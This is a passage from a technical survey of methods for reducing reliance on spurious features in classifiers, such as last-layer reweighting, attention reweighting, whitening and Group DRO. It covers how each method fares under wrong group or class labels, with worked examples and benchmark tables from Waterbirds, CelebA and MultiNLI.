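| Landbirds on land | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The first feature has a different value in every group, so it contains enough information to identify the bird. But the two kinds of bird alternate along its scale, and a linear layer using only this feature would have to separate them with a single threshold. Any threshold puts at least one whole group on the wrong side, so WGA is zero. The second feature contains no information about the bird, but the last layer can use it to subtract the background from the first. Weights of 1 and −3 give a score of exactly c.

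The subtraction depends on how precisely the second feature measures the background. If that feature also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, multiplying it by −3 increases the noise to 1.5, while the signal from the bird is only 1. About 25% of each group is then misclassified. No other linear weights give a higher WGA in this example, even with unlimited balanced data.

A small reweighting set may also fail to determine the right weights. Even without noise, if the first weight is 1, the second has to lie between −2 and −4. At −2, waterbirds on land score exactly zero, and above −2 the classifier gets them all wrong. A ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 weights to determine instead of two. The ℓ1 penalty in deep feature reweighting (DFR) helps with this, but it also discourages subtracting one feature from another. The weights 1 and −3 have a total absolute size of 4,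 while a feature that measured only the bird would need a weight of 1.

In many image networks, global average pooling just before the last layer further mixes the core and spurious features. The earlier layers produce feature maps, grids of numbers showing how strongly a feature responds at each place in the image, and pooling reduces each map to its average. For example, if a map has two cells over the bird and two over the background, a waterbird on land might give 4, 4, 0, 0 and a landbird on water 0, 0, 4, 4. Both average 2, so this feature no longer distinguishes the two images.

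Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this effect on a ten-class version of Dominoes, with a digit as the spurious feature and a small photograph as the core feature. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. If E_core is the change from replacing the photograph and E_spu the change from replacing the digit, the core effect percentage is the average of

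100 × E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

Whole feature maps typically scored around 50%, so they responded about equally to both halves. Individual locations within the maps often scored close to 0% or 100%, so the two signals were still separate before pooling. The final predictions scored 69.9% after ERM and 81.6% after DFR. A network trained on data in which the digit didn't predict the class scored 95.6%, so DFR closed less than half of the gap.

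### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for the same problem in photographs of skin lesions. The classifier has to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. They then applied DFR to a ResNet-50, with these accuracies in per cent:

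| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group under ERM, from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after DFR, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%.

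Much of the change looks like a shift in the classifier's threshold. On images without a patch, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The training set has 14,445 benign images and 1,914 malignant ones, which would bias ERM towards "benign". Any class-balanced sample would help correct that.

DFR set 65% of the new last layer's weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images, where about 80 of the 2,048 features remained. Le and colleagues then examined where individual features respond in an image. Some respond to the lesion alone, some to the patch or the edges of the picture, and some to the lesion when there is no patch but to the patch when there is one. DFR discarded features that respond only to the patch but kept some of the mixed ones. Class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the score, also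 showed that the patch still affected some predictions.

The maps are limited evidence, since the paper shows only a few examples and warns that such maps may be inaccurate. The accuracies also suggest that the patch still affects predictions. After DFR, accuracy is higher for lesions with a patch than for those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. If the patch simply pushed predictions towards "benign", it would lower accuracy on malignant lesions. The new layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, since all the patches on benign lesions are real and all those on malignant lesions are pasted. If so, the balanced set introduced a new spurious feature.

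### Shape and texture

The limits of a new last layer are clearest in the texture test by Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier. The test measured shape bias, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that are classified by shape. Fitting a new last layer to stylised images raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on them reached 81.4%. The frozen features probably don't represent shape in a form that a linear layer can fully use. A small reweighting set can't explain the gap, because the stylised collection has 1.2 million images.

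Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images nearly closed the gap in shape bias between the two methods, mostly because the whole network then relied on texture again. The methods still differed in other ways. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur.

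| Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| New last layer, mixed images | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| Whole network, mixed images | 27.6 | 45.7 |

Training a new last layer helped almost as much as training the whole network on renditions, but it helped very little on corrupted images. The ordinary network apparently already had useful features for renditions but gave them too little weight. Robustness to corruption seems to require different features.

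But a low shape bias doesn't prove that a network lacks shape features. Another ResNet-50, trained on the mixture and then fine-tuned on ordinary images, classified only 20.5% of the conflicting images by shape. It was still more accurate than the ordinary network on ordinary images and on both of these test sets. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the last layer can favour texture even when the features represent shape well.

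### Using features from every layer

If the final features have lost or mixed up useful information, an earlier layer may still contain it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore joined the outputs of all the layers into one vector and fitted a linear classifier to balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They selected the features with the largest weights and trained a new linear layer on them. They kept the original network frozen throughout.

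Compared with the same paper's DFR results, WGA rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gains are modest and somewhat uncertain. Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 88.3% on CelebA with ordinary DFR, and the HAM10000 gain is smaller than the 2.6-point uncertainty reported for DFR there.

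Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the early layers apparently added little to the final features. When Hameed and colleagues selected features with unbalanced data instead, more came from the early layers, perhaps because simple spurious features are strong there. The method therefore still depends on a balanced set, and it has to choose among many more features using the same small number of examples.

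### Retraining the pooling step

Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), the method proposed by Chew and Wang, goes back only one step, to the feature maps before pooling. Average pooling gives each of the P locations in a map a weight of 1/P. DAR replaces this with

hⱼ = Σₚ aⱼ(p) Aⱼ(p)

where Aⱼ(p) is the value of map j at location p and aⱼ(p) is the weight of that location. A small attention module computes the weights separately for each image, because the bird isn't always in the same place. In the earlier four-cell example, weights of one half on the bird cells and zero on the background would give 4 for the waterbird and 0 for the landbird, instead of 2 for both.

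DAR first trains the network with ERM, then freezes the convolutional layers and trains the attention module and a new last layer on a small balanced set. On Dominoes, this raised the core effect percentage to 95.2%, almost the same as for the network trained without the spurious correlation. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the last layer reached only 85.7%, even though it updates more weights than DAR. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing locations before averaging them, and not just from training more weights.

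The gains in accuracy were smaller. Chew and Wang used 1,000 balanced images and a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. They added two benchmarks with misleading backgrounds, Spawrious (AI-generated dogs) and SpuCo-Animals (four classes of animal). The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on test images that break the spurious correlation. Unlike WGA, this average can be high even when accuracy on one group is low.

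| Dataset | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| SpuCo-Animals | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR beat DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The table also usefully compares last-layer with full-network retraining, because Group DRO had the same 1,000 images added to its training set. Group DRO beat DFR on four datasets, though by only 0.4 points on Spawrious, and DFR did better on CelebA and UrbanCars. DAR, which keeps most of the network frozen, matched or beat Group DRO on every dataset except Waterbirds.

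DAR works only if the two features occupy at least partly different places in the image. It did about as well as DFR on a version of ColorMNIST, where the colour covers the digit. It should therefore be most useful when the spurious feature is something like a background, a patch or a chest drain.

### Whitening the features

The regularisation penalty on the last layer can also favour the spurious feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by whitening the features before fitting, which removes the correlations between them and gives every direction the same variance. DFR already rescales each feature separately, but that leaves the correlations in place.

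To see why this matters, consider an ℓ2 penalty of strength τ. Measured in whitened coordinates, it equals

τ Σⱼ vⱼ² / λⱼ

where λⱼ is the variance of the original features along direction j and vⱼ is the classifier's weight on the whitened version of that direction. Low-variance directions therefore cost more to use. In the two-feature bird example without noise, the features vary about 119 times as much along their main direction, which mostly reflects the background, as along the other. The weights that isolate the bird, 1 and −3, have a squared size of 10. After whitening, the same classifier has a squared size of 1, so the penalty discourages the subtraction much less.

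The paper also proves a result for a simplified model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. Suppose the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and matches the label in 90% of the examples, and both have a relative noise level of 0.1. With enough data, a classifier fitted to the whitened features gives the core feature a weight of about 0.97 and the spurious feature about 0.004. Even at five times the size, the spurious feature contributes only about 0.02 to the score, compared with about 0.97 for the core feature.

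On real data, whitening helped most when no group labels were available. It raised the WGA of a last layer fitted to class-balanced Waterbirds training data by 13.5 points. Combined with DFR, whitening also improved WGA on Waterbirds but made no statistically significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

The size of the reweighting set may explain this pattern. Holstege and colleagues used a Waterbirds validation set with only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard one, so each balanced DFR sample had 52 images. The samples had 728 images on CelebA and 3,678 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. The researchers attribute the pattern to DFR already relying less on high-variance directions on those two datasets. Under either explanation, whitening assumes that the spurious feature is the one with high variance, which may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI.

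### How much damage lies in the frozen layers?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the harm from biased training a last layer can repair. They trained networks on clean data, in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the class, and on skewed data, in which it almost always does. They also trained hybrids in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and others from skewed data. Write er(a, b) for the error on clean test images when the last layer learns from data a and the feature extractor from data b. For the feature extractor as a whole, they define two quantities:

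encoding = er(skewed, skewed) − er(skewed, clean)

forgetting = er(clean, skewed) − er(clean, clean)

Encoding measures how much the extractor's features cause a last layer trained on skewed data to rely on the spurious feature. Forgetting is the damage that remains even when the last layer is trained on clean data, so last-layer retraining can't repair it.

A ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error of 2.1% after training on clean data and 18.2% after training on skewed data. Training the last layer on clean data removed 67% of the difference, leaving an error of about 7.4%. Across three datasets and four architectures, this removed 67% to 88% of the extra error. Also training the block before the last layer on clean data removed 92% to 99%.

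The networks encoded spurious features mostly in earlier blocks and forgot core features mostly in later ones. Both processes involved more than one block, and the exact pattern varied. On CIFAR-10 images with a digit blended into one corner, encoding happened relatively early, while on CelebA most of it happened in the last block before the final layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the choice of layers to freeze should depend on the dataset and architecture.

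These results support unfreezing the last block as well as the last layer, but the conditions were favourable. The clean dataset was as large as the skewed one, and the clean last layer was trained alongside the extractor rather than afterwards. With only 1,000 balanced images, Chew and Wang gained little from retraining the last convolutional layer. The error here is also an average over clean test images, so the damage to the worst group could be larger.

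In the opposite hybrid, the extractor learned from clean data and only the last layer learned from skewed data. At most 0.6% of the extra error appeared on Waterbirds, and between 0.1% and 17.5% appeared on CelebA. This is the strongest argument for improving the features themselves, because it suggests that good features can protect a classifier even if its last layer learns from biased data. However, learning features this way requires a large clean dataset, which is usually unavailable.

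### Which feature wins in a language model?

Last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning can also favour different features when the training data doesn't settle which one is right. An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested this with pairs of perfectly correlated text features. For one pair, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose, so a classifier could use either the language or the presence of code. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code, to show which feature the classifier had learned. The fully fine-tuned model classified them by language.

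The experiment compared full fine-tuning with a probe, a linear classifier on the frozen model's activations, using 663 pairs of features drawn from a set of 37. Each feature had a strength score, and the difference between two scores predicts which feature the classifier will follow and by how much. The scores correctly predicted which feature the classifier followed in 92.4% of held-out pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for the probe. But the two methods ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

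The probe mostly followed whichever feature changed the activations more. Let d_A and d_B be the average changes in the activations caused by features A and B. If the training data always combines them, the two classes differ by d_A + d_B, and a simple probe points in that direction. On a test passage where A suggests one class and B the other, its score is proportional to

(d_A − d_B) · (d_A + d_B) = |d_A|² − |d_B|²

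so the feature with the larger change wins. This rule predicted the fine-tuned model's choices less well. Fine-tuning gave more weight to some small cues, such as a random string planted once in the passage, than their average effect on the activations would suggest.

When the prompt named the feature to classify by, the fine-tuned model usually relied on it more, while the probe barely changed. Describing the core feature in the prompt might therefore help full fine-tuning directly, as well as through group labels inferred from the description. Examples that broke the correlation affected both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

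The main comparison used no balanced data, so it shows which feature each method relies on by default, not how well DFR would separate the core feature from the spurious one. The researcher left most of the coding to AI tools and estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account is right, but thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

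## How much do wrong group labels hurt each kind of retraining?

Wrong group labels can quickly undo the gains from last-layer retraining when the reweighting set contains the spurious correlation, but they do almost no harm when it doesn't. Group DRO on the whole network has still worked fairly well with wrong labels in the few available tests. No one has yet tested both methods with the same wrong labels from a vision-language model, so it's unclear which is more sensitive to them.

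A group-label error gives an image the wrong attribute, such as "water" for a gull in a forest, but leaves its class correct. A class-label error gives the image the wrong class, such as "landbird" for the gull. CLIP's mistakes are group-label errors, because the class labels come with the dataset. Most experiments on noisy labels in this field concern class-label errors, which tend to do more damage.

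### How random errors upset the balance

Stromberg and colleagues, who proved that subsampling and weighting agree when data is unlimited, also worked out what wrong attribute labels do to both. Their model makes these assumptions:

- There are two classes and two attribute values. The classes are equally common, and the two minority groups are the same size.
- The features of each group form a symmetric cloud, such as a Gaussian, and all four clouds have the same shape.
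- Changing the class moves a cloud by the same amount on either background, in a direction unrelated to the effect of changing the background.
- Each attribute label flips with probability p, whatever the image looks like. All class labels are correct.
- The last layer minimises squared loss on unlimited data.

Under these assumptions, subsampling and weighting have the same WGA at every p. Their WGA falls steadily as p rises, and at p = 0.5 it equals that of ERM, which here means a last layer fitted without balancing. ERM doesn't use group labels, so errors in them don't affect it.

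A reweighting set of 10,000 images might have 200 waterbirds on land, 200 landbirds on water and 4,800 images in each majority group. If 5% of the background labels flip, 190 waterbirds on land keep the right label, but 240 waterbirds on water are wrongly labeled "land". The inferred group of waterbirds on land then has 430 images, and only 44% of them belong there. Even a low error rate adds many wrong images to the minority group, because the majority group is so much larger.

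Subsampling keeps all 430 and draws another 430 from the images labelled as waterbirds on water. Only about 191 of these 860 waterbirds are really on land. The same happens to the landbirds, so each true minority group makes up 11.1% of the "balanced" sample instead of 25%. In general, if π is the true share of each minority group, the share of images with that group's label is

π′ = (1 − p)π + p(½ − π)

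and the group's true share after balancing is

m = (1 − p)π / (4π′) + pπ / (4(½ − π′))

Weighting fails for the same reason. If a waterbird on water is mislabeled as a waterbird on land, it gets the same large weight as a real waterbird on land.

The effect on accuracy depends on how strong the two features are. Let D be the distance between the clouds of the two classes and S the distance between the clouds of the two backgrounds, both in standard deviations. For Gaussian clouds, the proof gives

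WGA = Φ((D² − cS²) / (2√(D² + c²S²))), with c = (1 − 4m) / (1 + 2m(1 − 2m)S²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c measures how much the last layer relies on the background. In a truly balanced sample, m is 25% and c is zero. The table works this out for true minority groups of 2% each and S = 4.

| Wrong attribute labels | Inferred minority examples that are real | True share of each minority group after balancing | WGA if D = 4 | WGA if D = 2 |
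|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% | 98% | 84% |
| 5% | 44% | 11.1% | 95% | 65% |
| 10% | 27% | 6.9% | 93% | 50% |
| 20% | 14% | 3.8% | 87% | 32% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 77% | 20% |

The balance collapses at the same rate whether the background is as strong as the bird or twice as strong, but accuracy falls far more in the second case. With 5% of the labels wrong, it falls by less than three points when the two are equally strong and by 19 points when the background is stronger, which is almost a third of what balancing had gained.

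### Last-layer retraining on the benchmarks

Stromberg and colleagues then flipped attribute labels at random in real data. They fitted the last layer on half of the validation set and kept the other half, with correct group labels, for tuning. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Method | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Balancing classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
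| CelebA | Weighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | Subsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| MultiNLI | Weighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| Waterbirds | Subsampling | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Weighting | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| CivilComments | Subsampling | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| CivilComments | Weighting | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 |

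The last column helps explain the others because attribute errors don't change the class labels, so they don't reduce the benefit of balancing the classes. On CelebA, a last layer fitted with no balancing had a WGA of 44.3%. Balancing the classes raised it to 74.5%, and correct gender labels added about 12 more points. When 20% of the gender labels were wrong, subsampling lost seven of those 12 points. On MultiNLI, correct attribute labels added about eight points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when 10% of the labels were wrong.

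CelebA also shows that a low error rate can spoil a small group. Half of the validation set contains about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. If 5% of the gender labels are wrong, about 72 of the women are labeled as men and about 86 of the men keep the right label, so almost half of the inferred "blond men" are women.

These losses may be larger with language-inferred labels, because the researchers tuned the penalty strength on correct group labels, which someone relying on CLIP wouldn't have.

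### Why Waterbirds hides the errors

On Waterbirds, retraining worked just as well when 20% of the group labels were wrong, because the validation set splits its birds evenly between backgrounds and so has no correlation to remove. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, about 27 of the 133 waterbirds on each background get the wrong label, so the two inferred groups stay the same size. A sample balanced on them still has half its waterbirds on land. In the formula above, π = 25% gives m = 25% for every p.

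Attribute labels therefore add almost nothing when the last layer is retrained on Waterbirds validation data. Subsampling to balance only the classes reached 91.4%, less than a point below subsampling with correct group labels. LADDER fits its last layers on this validation set, so its high WGA on Waterbirds is weak evidence that its inferred labels are accurate. B2T found that Group DRO did as well with inferred labels as with true ones. This result is more informative because it comes from the biased training set.

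### RAD, an alternative that ignores attribute labels

If attribute labels are unreliable, a method could find the minority examples without them. Stromberg and colleagues propose Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), which works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the frozen features of the unbalanced reweighting set, with a very strong ℓ1 penalty.
2. Mark every example that this classifier gets wrong as a minority example.
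3. Fit a new last layer to the whole set, multiplying the loss on the marked examples by a constant. The values tried ranged from 4 to 40, depending on the dataset.

The strong penalty leaves the first classifier with only a few features. On unbalanced data, these should be mostly the spurious ones, so the classifier's mistakes should be the examples that break the correlation. When the researchers used an ℓ2 penalty in the first step instead, WGA fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments.

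RAD doesn't use attribute labels for retraining, so its WGA stays the same however many of them are wrong. According to the paper's abstract, RAD overtakes label-based methods when 5% of the labels are wrong, but the results on CelebA and MultiNLI support 10%. At 5%, RAD's WGA was 83.5% on CelebA, above weighting but below subsampling, and 68.5% on MultiNLI, above subsampling but below weighting. At 10%, it beat both methods on both datasets. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, RAD was slightly ahead even without wrong labels, which is unsurprising because group labels add so little there. RAD still needs some correct group labels for tuning.

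### Group DRO with mixed groups

Group DRO responds to wrong group labels differently, because it sets its weights by the loss. If a share r of an inferred minority group really belongs there, the algorithm sees the loss

L̂ = r L_minority + (1 − r) L_majority

If 44% of the images in an inferred group are really waterbirds on land and the rest are waterbirds on water, the group's average loss is 0.77, using the invented losses from the earlier Group DRO example (1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water). That is about half the true minority loss, but still the highest of the four inferred groups, so Group DRO keeps shifting weight towards it.

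This gives Group DRO a possible advantage over fixed balancing. If Group DRO eventually divides all its weight equally between the two inferred minority groups, each true minority group gets 22% of the total weight. That is close to the 25% it would get in a correctly balanced sample, and twice the 11% it gets from balancing at the same error rate. The advantage comes from the loss, not the number of layers trained, so a last layer trained with Group DRO should have it too.

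The loss on a true group can be high even when the loss on the inferred group is low. If the inferred group's loss falls to 0.3 and only 44% of its members actually belong to the true group, those members' average loss could be as high as 0.3/0.44 = 0.68. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) bounds how far a model that meets a fairness criterion on the inferred groups can violate it on the true ones, and proposes training methods that guard against such violations.

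*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) takes a more cautious approach when some group labels are missing. Its method, *Worst-off DRO*, considers the group assignments that fit the known group proportions and minimises the loss under whichever assignment makes it highest. With high probability, the true assignment is among those considered, so this loss is an upper bound on the true Group DRO loss.

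A whole network can also memorise its training data, which weakens Group DRO even when the labels are correct. Memorising an image does no direct harm if only its group label is wrong, but if its class label is wrong, the network learns the wrong class.

### Group DRO with inferred groups in practice

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, trained whole networks on groups from several sources and measured how accurate the groups were. One source was CLIP, prompted with a phrase for each background. The others were classifiers that they trained to recognise the background, using group labels from either the whole Waterbirds validation set or 5% of it, about 60 images.

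The middle columns show the percentage of images in each true group that got the right background label. The last column shows the WGA of ordinary Group DRO, which reached 90.7% with true labels.

| Source of the labels | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole validation set | 95.1 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 97.1 | 88.0 |
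| Classifier, 5% of validation set | 89.4 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 87.5 |
| CLIP | 97.3 | 88.6 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 87.6 |

When errors are weighted by training group size, the classifier trained on 5% of the validation set gave about 10% of the images the wrong group label, and CLIP about 3%. Yet Group DRO's WGA was almost the same with either set of labels, about three points below its result with true labels. Only about a third of the images that the less accurate classifier placed in the minority group belonged there, with about 54 waterbirds on land grouped with 98 waterbirds on water. ERM had a WGA of 63.2%, so Group DRO still corrected most of the reliance on the background.

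On CelebA, the losses were smaller. Group DRO reached 88.7% with true labels, 87.8% with CLIP's labels and 87.5% with labels from the classifier trained on 5% of the validation set. Both losses are smaller than the true-label result's standard deviation of 1.5 points, so either could be noise.

Ghosal and Li's own method, PG-DRO, replaces the yes-or-no group label with a probability. If s₁ and s₂ are CLIP's similarities between the image and the two background phrases, the probability of the first background is

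exp(s₁/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T))

and the loss on an image counts towards each group in proportion to its probability. The temperature T determines how decisive the labels are. For the gull described earlier, with similarities of 0.27 and 0.21, T = 0.1 gives a 65% probability of land and T = 0.01 gives 99.8%. An image that shows both a shore and the sea can then belong partly to each group.

Replacing CLIP's hard labels with probabilities raised WGA from 87.6% to 89.4% on Waterbirds and from 87.8% to 88.8% on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain recovered more than half of the loss, which suggests that much of the harm came from uncertain images that hard labels had forced into one group. Last-layer retraining could use the same probabilities as weights, but the paper tests only whole networks.

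Group DRO can work well even with the wrong attribute, if it is related to the right one. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four other attributes, which together with hair colour made 64 groups. WGA on the four true groups was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for Group DRO with the gender labels, so the substitute labels kept 84% of the improvement over ERM.

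### CLIP's errors follow the bird

The theory for the last layer assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, but CLIP's errors in the table above depend on the type of bird. On land, CLIP mislabelled the background of 2.7% of landbirds and 16.1% of waterbirds. On water, it mislabelled the background of 11.4% of landbirds and 1.7% of waterbirds. The bird seems to influence how CLIP labels the background. Seabirds mostly appear near the sea in internet photographs, so CLIP could have learned the same association that the group labels are supposed to remove.

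Errors that mainly move minority examples into the majority upset the group balance less than random errors do. CLIP missed nine of the 56 waterbirds on land and wrongly added only about 18 waterbirds on water to that group, so 72% of the inferred group was correctly labeled. If labels had flipped at random at the same 16.1% rate, about 170 waterbirds on water would have joined the group, and only 22% of it would have been correctly labeled.

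But the examples CLIP misses are probably not typical. Ghosal and Li attribute its poor result on waterbirds on land to ambiguous backgrounds that a simple phrase doesn't capture. If the hard images are missing, both retraining methods learn mainly from clear cases, such as a gull in dense bamboo, and may do badly on a gull beside a forest pond. Random flips don't have this effect, because they remove easy and hard images alike.

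At the same error rates, even CLIP's structured errors would hardly affect the usual test of last-layer retraining, which fits the last layer on Waterbirds validation data. A sample balanced with CLIP's labels would have about 56% of its waterbirds on land and 54% of its landbirds on water, close to the intended 50%.

CLIP's error rate also depends on the attribute. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, reported how accurately it labelled spurious attributes in the worst group of each dataset. A large version of CLIP scored 97.1% for gender in CelebA, 85.3% for indoor and outdoor scenes in MetaShift and 72.0% for backgrounds in Waterbirds. A smaller version scored 95.8%, 84.9% and 68.1%. The Waterbirds figures are well below Ghosal and Li's 83.9%, so the choice of model and phrases probably matters too.

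The larger version did slightly better on all three datasets, but bigger models don't reliably avoid spurious associations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, a July 2026 study, tested 194 vision-language models on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, which has two spurious features. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.48 for WGA on CelebA, but only 0.05 for WGA on UrbanCars. In pairs of models that differed only in size, the larger model's WGA on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, though the difference varied widely.

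The training data mattered more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion image-text pairs, had an average WGA of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. General accuracy predicted WGA poorly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had WGAs of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

The study asked the models to identify the type of car, not the background, so it doesn't directly measure errors in group labels. But the same associations could also work in reverse, so that a pickup truck makes a model more likely to label a city street as countryside. Switching to a larger model therefore doesn't guarantee better group labels, and overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on the minority groups.

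### When the class labels are wrong

Class-label errors cause a different problem, because no model should fit them. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates this with a small example containing two majority groups of 450 examples and a minority group of 100, in which 20% of the class labels in one majority group are wrong. The model was too simple to memorise the wrong labels, so the mislabelled group always had the highest loss, and Group DRO trained on it alone. A group with a fifth of its labels flipped at random can't have an average log loss below about 0.50 unless the model memorises them. Group DRO would therefore not train on a clean minority group with a loss of 0.4.

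Methods that look for minority examples among a model's mistakes have the same weakness. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that having even 10% of class labels wrong could harm such methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, because mislabelled images also have a high loss. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that JTT, a whole-network method of this kind, gave extra weight mainly to mislabelled examples and then memorised them.

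RAD is vulnerable too, although it retrains only the last layer. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tested it with wrong class labels and proposed kNN-RAD. This method replaces each example's class label with the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the frozen feature space, then runs RAD. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random and an image's 11 nearest neighbours all truly belong to its class, the vote is wrong about 1% of the time.

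Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, with wrong labels in the data that trained the whole network. They also proposed POTER, a method that compares each training image with validation images that have the same class label and come mainly from the minority groups. Training images with features similar to those of the validation images get large weights, and POTER then trains the whole network once with those weights.

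The table gives WGA on Waterbirds, in per cent, at different rates of wrong class labels. Only the reweighting set had errors in the first four rows, and the training set had them in the last three.

| Method | Weights retrained | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling | Last layer | 92.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 78.1 |
| Group weighting | Last layer | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
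| RAD | Last layer | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| kNN-RAD | Last layer | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| kNN-RAD | Last layer | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Whole network | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| POTER | Whole network | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Differences in the data explain a large part of last-layer retraining's apparent robustness advantage over Group DRO in the first and sixth rows. Groups usually follow the recorded class, so a landbird on land with the wrong class label becomes a "waterbird on land". If 10% of the class labels in the Waterbirds training set are wrong, about 350 such landbirds join the 50 waterbirds on land that keep their label, and only 13% of the group is correctly labeled. At the same error rate in the more balanced validation set, 72% of the group is correctly labeled. Subsampling therefore used much cleaner groups, and its feature extractor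 had learned from correct labels.

That second advantage made an 18-point difference to kNN-RAD's WGA. With 30% of labels wrong, its WGA was 86.9% when the feature extractor had learned from clean labels and 68.9% when it hadn't. It did even worse when Jo and colleagues put all the errors in the minority groups. As the error rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, its WGA on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3%. Once most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong, the vote spreads errors instead of correcting them. With 11 neighbours and 60% of labels wrong, the vote is wrong about three times in four.

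POTER's robustness depends on a validation set with correct class and group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean group-labelled set to choose its weights. With up to 40% of the class labels wrong in the rest of the held-out data, its WGA fell only slightly, because nearly all the mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero.

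Stromberg and colleagues advise against expecting label spreading to clean up CLIP's group labels too. A well-trained network gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster, so neighbours usually share a class, but its training doesn't make it separate the groups in the same way. This advice may be too pessimistic for Waterbirds, where Fazla and Hashemi found that images with similar features often share a background. Even there, a vote among neighbours could correct only scattered errors. If CLIP mislabels a whole cluster of similar images, such as gulls beside forest ponds, each image's neighbours will have the same wrong label.

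### Which method is more fragile?

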